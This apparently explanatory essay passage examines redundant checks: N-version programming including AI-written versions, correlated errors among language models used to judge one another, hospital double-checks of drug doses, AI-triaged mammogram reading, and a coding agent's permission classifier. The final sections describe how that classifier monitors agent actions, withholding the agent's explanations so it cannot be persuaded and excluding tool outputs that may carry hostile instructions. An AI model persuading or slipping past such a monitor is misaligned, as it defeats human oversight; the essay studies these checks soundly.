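Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment. Avizienis wrote that it had measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". The group also objected that the problem was small, that 200 tests were too few, and that proper N-version programming needed stricter rules for keeping programmers apart. They said their own experiments had not found the same trouble.

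Knight and Leveson answered these points around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an experiment by Kelly, though they acknowledged that Kelly might have chosen difficult test cases on purpose. They attributed the critics' different results to counting only identical mistakes in the code. A vote fails when most of the versions fail on the same input, even if their mistakes differ, and Knight and Leveson had found joint failures caused by faults in unrelated parts of two programs. They found no sign that the critics had ever tested whether versions fail independently. A NASA team that included Kelly did test this, on 20 programs developed much as the critics recommended, and also rejected independence.

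The reply is less convincing on how widely the result applies. Students wrote the programs in all these experiments, the programs were small, and nobody had compared strict and loose methods on the same problem. One Irvine student with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none, but that is a single pair. Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that their result might not hold for other programs.

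Voting still helped in their data. A vote among three versions lowered the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the voting formula predicts a rate of about 0.000001, so the real groups failed roughly 30 times as often as predicted. This gap matters most for certifying aircraft, where the permitted failure rates are far too low to measure. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at such rates, no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently either.

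### The same test with AI coding agents

Writing a program several times is expensive, so N-version programming remained rare outside safety-critical work, but language models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to 23 models, run through five agent systems including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 entrance tests.

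Out of a million inputs, 429 made two or more of the 48 programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code reports 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs alone, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs, so at least 416 of the 429 inputs must have made two or more programs in each language fail.

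Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. Independent versions with the same failure rates would have averaged less than one failure per million. The 1986 experiment found a seventeenfold improvement, compared with threefold here, but one student's program had caused half of all the individual failures in that experiment, and voting easily corrects for a single bad program.

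Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. This partly contradicts Knight and Leveson, who found no harmful ambiguity in the same document. If the newer analysis is right, a clearer specification would remove some of the shared failures, but the hard parts would remain.

### How much of the possible gain does voting achieve?

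The missile program is only one problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, solved them in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. One prompt just asked for a program, another told the model to reason step by step, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts for each combination of model, language and prompt gave 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 in all. As in the older experiments, programs had to pass an entrance test, here of three basic cases, and 41% failed it.

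The researchers checked whether the remaining programs failed together by comparing the number of failures each pair shared with the number expected by chance. Suppose two programs each fail four of ten tests. Chance predicts 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6 shared failures, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they share three failures, the pair is 1.75 standard deviations above chance, and if they share all four, it is 3 above. The study's average was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Part of this excess arises because some tests are harder than others, which the comparison only partly allows for, but shared failures make a vote among the programs less reliable whatever their cause.

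Nogueira and colleagues then measured what these shared failures cost. They define reliability as the share of problems on which a program, or a majority vote among several, passes every test. Redundancy effectiveness is

(reliability with voting − average reliability of one version) ÷ (reliability with voting if failures were independent − average reliability of one version).

A redundancy effectiveness of 1 means voting achieved all the gain expected if failures were independent, and 0 means it achieved none. In a small example, there are 100 groups of three programs, and every program fails one of ten tests. No program is fully correct, so a single version has zero reliability. If failures were independent, the voting formula gives a 2.8% chance that a majority fails any given test, so a majority would pass all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 75%. Voting should then produce a fully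 correct result in about 75 groups. If it does so in only 33, redundancy effectiveness is 33/75 = 0.44.

That is also roughly what the study found. One version was fully correct 88% of the time, a vote among three was fully correct 90% of the time, and a vote among five 91%. The effectiveness figure implies that a vote among five independent versions would have reached about 95%. Voting among five removed a quarter of the failures, whereas it would have removed more than half if the versions had been independent.

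| How the researchers chose the versions | Redundancy effectiveness, three versions | Redundancy effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two prompting strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

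Mixing models helped most. In groups of three, all twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with more copies of themselves. Mixing languages helped less, and asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The results also depended heavily on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.69 with five versions, while one pair of weak models did worse with five versions than with one.

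But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was fully correct 98% of the time, compared with 97% in its best pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who can identify the best model for a job should try it alone before paying to run several.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. Programs can therefore have the same fault even when their test results differ.

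Contest problems have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, so Nogueira and colleagues think ordinary software would show even less independence. But they left out the largest models, as well as problems that most programs either solved or failed badly. Ron and colleagues used more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and also found shared failures.

### Models that check other models

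Developers also use models to judge one another's answers, and a model that makes the same mistake as the one it is checking will approve it. Two papers from 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* by Goel and colleagues, examined these shared errors. According to Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), both papers found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their individual error rates would predict.

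In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked whether a checker from another model family solves the problem. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

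p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose that two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but having each checker accept only 15% of false claims reduces it more, to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations across 15 open-weight models, one for pairs from the same family and one for pairs from different families. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Measured directly, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another way of reading the activity, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a checker from a different family makes errors less correlated, but choosing a more accurate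 checker can help more.

Shared errors are hard to measure in use because developers usually don't know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also ask the models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two models each accept both claims, they certainly share an error, even if nobody has looked up the answer. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look like correct agreement. The method therefore gives only a minimum for shared error, which is least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves.

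Models' errors can be even more alike in numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though on different questions. If errors are equally large and have the same correlation ρ with each other, averaging n forecasts is equivalent to averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three forecasters are then equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77 and about 2.1 at 0.2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 for rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 when extreme values are given less weight. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

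If a model's maker or family is a poor guide, developers need another way to choose models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' answers compressed together. Answers with a similar structure compress better. They then removed the part of this similarity that came only from the answers' length and the characters in them. On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs whose answers to the prompts differed more tended to give fewer of the same wrong answers, but the relationship was modest (an average partial correlation of −0.22).

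Groups of five chosen in this way gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under a majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. When at least four of the five had to agree, the chosen groups mostly left more questions unanswered, and were not right more often on those they did answer. Tieman and Markou suspect the benefit is small because even models from 20 providers offer little diversity to choose from.

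### Do more capable models err more alike?

More capable models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all the models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions about what a hint meant. Three copies of a model read the opening rounds of 250 games and separately inferred each player's convention. The results below cover only players about whom the copies had some evidence.

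| Team of three | One reader wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Worth this many independent readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini copies | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 copies | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 copies | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 copies | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 copies | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.11 |
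| Different Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The last column is the logarithm of the chance that all three are wrong, divided by the logarithm of the chance that one is. From the weakest model to the strongest, the error rate of one reader fell by almost two thirds, while joint failures fell by less than half. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three other copies all did the same 78% of the time, against 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. At its highest reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) but was no more accurate about these players. A group of different Claude models did better than a group of Opus 5.5 copies, even though its members were less accurate on average.

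Much of the overlap in errors comes from players who are hard for any model to predict. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated how many joint errors this difficulty would cause by itself. GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 had no more than that, but Opus 5.5 had 1.66 times as many. The extra errors were specific to that model, and mixing models removed them. People show a milder form of the same pattern, with groups of three human forecasters all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

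It is less certain whether capability also makes different models err alike. According to Beaumaster and Schrater, both 2025 papers found that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong. On Nogueira and colleagues' contest problems, however, stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that the weak ones shared, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. The studies used different tasks and measures, and estimates of excess agreement also depend on how researchers adjust for question difficulty. The evidence about copies of the same model is more consistent. Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs written by the same strong model still had closely correlated failures, so a second copy of a good model is a weak check on the first.

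### What the extra models buy

Redundancy among models usually prevents some failures, but the computation required grows at least in proportion to the number of models. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) measured about 8,100 tokens per decision for a panel of two model checkers and 82,700 for a panel of seven.

Nogueira and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of when voting among several versions is worthwhile. Using five versions instead of one prevented about three failures per 100 problems and required four extra versions for each problem. The extra versions are worth writing if a failure costs more than about 130 times as much as writing one version (4 / 0.03). If the versions had failed independently, the threshold would have been about 60 times. When a model can write a version for ten cents, a failure would have to cost more than about $13, not counting the cost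 of running five programs every time. Many software failures cost far more than that, so voting can be worthwhile even though it achieves less than half the gain it would if versions failed independently. In that study, though, switching from an average model to the best one prevented more failures than voting did and needed only one program.

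## Second checks in hospitals: drug doses and mammograms

Redundancy in hospitals mostly uses extra staff time. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it, and many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In both cases, researchers have measured what the second person adds, and a large Swedish trial has tested whether AI can identify which mammograms need a second reader.

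### Two nurses and one dose

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Johanna Westbrook (2026), a patient safety researcher at Macquarie University, traces the double-checking of medicines to the United States in the 1960s. She says hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering and adopted it widely without ever testing whether it worked on a ward. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and colleagues (2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required one for every medicine given to a child.

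The evidence behind these policies is thin. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for every study up to October 2018 that measured the practice in hospitals, and found 13. Six recorded only how often nurses followed the rule, and none measured harm to patients. Of the three good-quality studies, one found significantly fewer errors with double checks, one found no significant difference, and one did not compare error rates. The review found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors.

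The weaker studies mostly favoured double-checking, but they had serious flaws. The largest covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for elderly patients. The recorded error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a difference of one error for about every 1,160 doses. But some types of error came to light only if staff chose to report them, and errors fell on all three wards as the study went on. In an American insulin trial, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the other group's medical records, which would make double-checking look better than it was.

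Westbrook, a co-author of the review, also led a study at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the children's records. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, in which the second nurse checks the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. The nurses double-checked 93.5% of these doses, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In the rest, one nurse gave the other some of the information to be checked, which researchers call a primed check.

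The primed checks made no detectable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 with an incomplete check or none. These rates are high because the researchers counted as an error any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. Koyama and colleagues estimate that only 1% to 4% of administration errors harm the patient.

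A modest benefit is still possible, because only 231 doses lacked a complete double check, and the adjusted results are compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. The time required is clearer. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nurse-hours a day.

For another 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to get a second check, and they asked for one on 416. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without. If the checks caused the whole difference, it took about 12 checks, or some 80 minutes of work, to prevent one error. The nurses who asked for checks may have differed from the others in other ways, though nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask, which should have made the checked doses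 look worse. Westbrook's 2026 article describes double-checking as performed in practice as having no safety benefit, but her own results for these optional checks are more favourable.

### Independent and primed checks

A dose calculation shows why priming matters. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 18 kg, so the child needs 18 × 5 = 90 mg. The vial holds 50 mg in 2 mL (25 mg per mL), so the correct volume is 90 / 25 = 3.6 mL. The first nurse misreads the label as 50 mg per mL and draws up 90 / 50 = 1.8 mL, half the dose.

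In a primed check, a nurse shows a colleague the syringe and explains that 90 mg at 50 mg per mL comes to 1.8 mL. The colleague repeats the division, gets 1.8 and agrees. In an independent check, the colleague starts from the prescription and the vial, works out 3.6 mL and writes it down before seeing the first nurse's figure. The two numbers differ, so the nurses stop and look for the mistake.

An independent check works well here because the mistake was one nurse's slip. *Independent Double Checks* (2019), guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), distinguishes such slips from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second person rarely repeats a slip but may well misread the same label. This is a common-cause failure, and having the nurses check separately does not remove it.

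Calculating a dose twice won't catch an error in the prescription itself. If the doctor meant to prescribe 0.5 mg per kilogram and wrote 5, two nurses working independently would both arrive at 3.6 mL and give ten times the intended dose. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, divide checking into three activities. Two people can calculate a dose fully independently, but they can't compare a label with a prescription that way, because each has to read one before looking for the same information in the other, though reading the digits from right to left may help. Noticing that a prescription makes no sense requires professional knowledge, and they recommend doing this at a separate time, since people find it hard to switch from routine comparison to critical thinking.

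Hospitals seldom explain any of this to their staff. In Halligan and colleagues' sample, 63% of policies required double checks to be independent, but only 26% gave further detail on how to do one or why independence matters. The researchers also surveyed 48 medication safety officers, and 4% of them thought staff always followed the policy. One officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?".

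A second check can also fail when the checkers look directly at the mistake. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the incorrect step without recognising that it was wrong.

Telling checkers what to look for may help more than adding another checker. In one simulation that ISMP summarises, nurses acting as second checkers caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity.

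### Tests with planted errors

Simulations can measure how well double checks work when nurses actually do them. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to use either a single or a double check while treating a simulated patient. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Of the pairs assigned a double check, 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of those assigned a single check. All the double-check pairs caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-check pairs.

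The numbers behind this apparently strong support for double-checking are small: 33% was seven pairs and 9% was two. The double-check group also handled insulin while the single-check group handled the sedative midazolam, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. Pfeiffer and colleagues add that finding the two errors took different skills. Nurses could find the wrong drug by comparing labels, but to find the wrong dose, they had to know that the prescription did not suit the patient's weight. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a first nurse who had noticed a problem.

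*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested independent checks directly. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, giving medicines that contained planted errors. Each pair used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double checks caught 77.7%. Double checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

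If the second nurse had been as good as the first and their misses had been independent, the pair would have missed about 11% of errors (0.337 × 0.337) and caught 89%. The real pairs achieved roughly half of that gain, close to the figure that Nogueira and colleagues found for voting among AI-written programs. Some errors were presumably hard for both nurses. The nurses also tried less hard in pairs, showing the tendency to leave a job to others that Sagan had predicted for guards.

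This effect was strongest among nurses with less than five years' experience, who caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. They caught 73% of errors alone and 67% with the independent double check, a difference that could be chance, while experienced nurses improved from 63% to 83%. Many hospitals would expect a second check to help beginners most, and on the Sydney wards the less experienced nurses were the ones who asked for one. The difference between the groups is less certain than the overall result because each group was small.

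Both arrangements probably also worked better in the simulation than they would on a real ward. There were 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, far more than the number of dangerous errors on a real ward, and people who keep finding mistakes are likely to stay alert. The nurses told the researchers that independent double checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

### Keeping the second nurse for dangerous drugs

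The American institute does not want hospitals to abandon double checks. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, its reply to the 2019 review, ISMP argues that a lack of good studies does not prove that the checks fail. It also claims that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with double checks, but the studies agree less than this suggests. In one of them, covering 12 rural American hospitals, nine of ten observed errors reached the patient where staff used double checks, against 16 of 23 with single checks. In another, the whole difference was between four reported errors and five.

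ISMP's estimate of the benefit of a double check is also generous. In its guidance, ISMP uses a detection rate of 95%, from studies of pharmacists checking prescriptions and drug orders, to calculate that a second check would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Douglass and colleagues found a detection rate of 33% for a wrong dose at the bedside. At that rate, a second check would cut the error rate from 10% to only 6.7%.

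The institute's advice on where to use the checks is better supported. It recommends them only for selected high-risk drugs and tasks, not for every dose given to a child or every drug on its high-alert list. Nurses have enough time to do each check properly if there are only a few, used where they matter most. The institute also wants hospitals to consider stronger safeguards first. A barcode scanner can compare a drug with the prescription more reliably than a second nurse can, but a second nurse may be the best defence against a wrongly programmed infusion pump.

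Koyama and colleagues point out that few errors cause harm, so even a large fall in errors might prevent little harm. ISMP answers that this is a reason to concentrate checks on drugs where a mistake could be catastrophic. Both points follow from the break-even condition for an approval gate, which weighs the harm prevented against the burden of checking. No trial has shown that selective checks prevent harm, and one would have to be large because the harms it counted would be rare.

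Some hospitals have started removing the double-check rule. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, deaths, length of stay and reported errors did not increase significantly. Reported errors are a weak measure, because staff cannot report a mistake that nobody has noticed.

English researchers are preparing a more careful test. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, a protocol by Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (June 2026), describes a feasibility study on six hospital wards or services, with a randomised trial to follow. Single checks will become the default, and the hospitals' software will stop requiring a second signature. New or temporary nurses can still ask a colleague about one part of the task, such as a complex calculation, without repeating the whole check.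 The protocol lists delay among the harms of the present system, since patients may wait for urgent medicines while a nurse looks for a colleague.

### An AI score that decides who needs two readers

Radiologists reading mammograms face the same staff shortage, but a screening result can usually wait for a second opinion. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* explains that European guidelines recommend having two radiologists read each mammogram, though many countries struggle to find enough of them. In Germany, the two read independently and may refer a case to a consensus conference, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that, even with double reading, screening in the German programme detected only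 about 70% of cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a way to use fewer readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

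*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) compared what screening found in the two groups. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final result, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a screening has found nothing and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

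| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of women without cancer wrongly recalled | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The 44% refers to readings, not minutes, and a high-risk image may take longer to read than an ordinary one.

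The saving was possible because most of the detected cancers were in a small group of women with the highest risk score. An earlier analysis covered the first 80,033 women, about 40,000 of them in the AI group. Knowt's *MASAI Trial*, a set of study notes on that analysis, reports that 2,875 women in the AI group had the highest risk score and that screening found cancer in 208 of them, or one in 14. Among the other 37,000 or so, screening found only about 36 cancers, roughly one per 1,000 women.

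Suppose that, in either group, a second radiologist would find one extra cancer for every ten that the first finds. Finding one more cancer would then take about 140 second readings among the high-risk women and about 10,000 among the others. But these counts include only cancers that somebody found. If the program gave a low score to an image with a visible tumour, and the single radiologist also missed it, the cancer would appear only later, which is why the final result on interval cancers was important.

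### How many missed cancers did the trial prevent?

Gommers and colleagues designed the final analysis to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading. Before the trial, they decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside the limit. An 18% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening was about as safe as double reading by this measure. It does not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, a point that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also makes.

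There is stronger evidence that more cancers were detected with AI, although it took the full trial to establish this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in medicine, notes that the difference in the earlier analysis was not quite statistically significant. In the full trial, 29% more cancers were detected per woman screened in the AI group.

The rates in the table imply that AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers than double reading, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous tumours that doctors could treat earlier. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever harm the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Both kinds raise the share of cancers found at screening, so a higher share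 does not by itself show that women benefited.

The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively. A small tumour that has not spread could be a dangerous one found early or a slow-growing one that would have stayed harmless. Results from later screening rounds would help distinguish these cases, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find next time.

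### A second reader for some of the images

MASAI gave radiologists the AI's marks and also cut most second readings. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers, while having fewer second readings may have meant missing a few, and the trial reports only the combined effect. It had no group with one radiologist and no AI, so it cannot show how many cancers a screening programme would miss if it dropped the second reader without adding AI. Every woman in the AI group still had at least two checks, one by the AI and one by a person.

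The human check was also primed, because the radiologist saw the program's score and marks. Primed checks appeared to add nothing on the Sydney wards, but with mammograms the program and radiologist together found more cancers than two radiologists did. A likely reason is that the program made its own assessment, while a nurse who repeats a colleague's division adds very little. A radiologist could still trust a low score too readily.

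Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists unaware of the AI's results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Neither difference was significant, and both arrangements met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone, so adding a different kind of reader could still help. In a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each image, a study found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. The review pools the three trials but advises against using the combined figure because the trials addressed different questions.

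Studies of routine screening found similar results. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with a similar recall rate. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the programme introduced AI, while false-positive recalls fell from 2.4% to 1.6% and the reading workload fell by a third. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the improvement.

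Hospitals with double-check rules choose cases by broad category, such as every injection or every dose for a child. Nurses then spend most of their effort on doses that one of them would have got right alone, and have little time to check any dose independently. In MASAI, the estimated risk in each image determined whether it got a second check. The nearest equivalent on the Sydney wards was a double check that a nurse chose to ask for, and only these checks were associated with fewer errors. The comparison is loose, because the nurses' choices were not randomised and mammograms are far more uniform than drug doses. Still, a second check seems to be more useful when cases are chosen individually rather than by category.

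This makes the whole arrangement depend on the selector. If the program's scores became less accurate, for example on images from a new machine, more women with cancer would have their mammograms read by only one radiologist, who would see the same misleading score. Kristina Lång, one of the trial's authors, therefore wants screening programmes to monitor AI continuously after they introduce it. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, and that several Swedish and Danish programmes have already adopted AI, largely because they are short of radiologists.

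## Asking the user's permission before an AI coding agent acts

A coding agent can delete files or change a live database within seconds, so developers usually make it get approval first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve nearly every consequential action, much as many English hospitals have two nurses check every medicine for a child. In August 2026, Anthropic gave most of these reviews to a second AI model. It also published an experiment in which people and the model judged the same dangerous commands.

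### Manual mode and auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, edits a file, installs a missing package and runs the test again. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read the project's files without asking. Before most actions that edit a file, run a command or use the network, it shows the user the proposed action and waits for them to allow or refuse it. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day.

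Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode sorts actions into three groups. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching the code, run at once. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can undo them. Most other actions, including commands, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block the action, it reviews it again, this time writing out its reasoning, and the second decision replaces the first.

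The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A nurse who calculates a dose before hearing a colleague's answer has the same kind of independence. The classifier also doesn't see what the agent's tools return, such as the text of a web page, because it may contain hostile instructions.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an automated job with no user to ask, the program stops.

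Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Users can still choose manual mode.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

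Before the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Auto mode judged the same commands.

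| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding auto mode to human review would prevent most of the testers' misses. The combined total is only six more commands than auto mode caught alone.

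The person adds little mainly because they miss so much, and correlated errors explain little of the result. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%. With AI-written programs, by contrast, every version was fairly reliable, and shared mistakes limited the gain from adding more.

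The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

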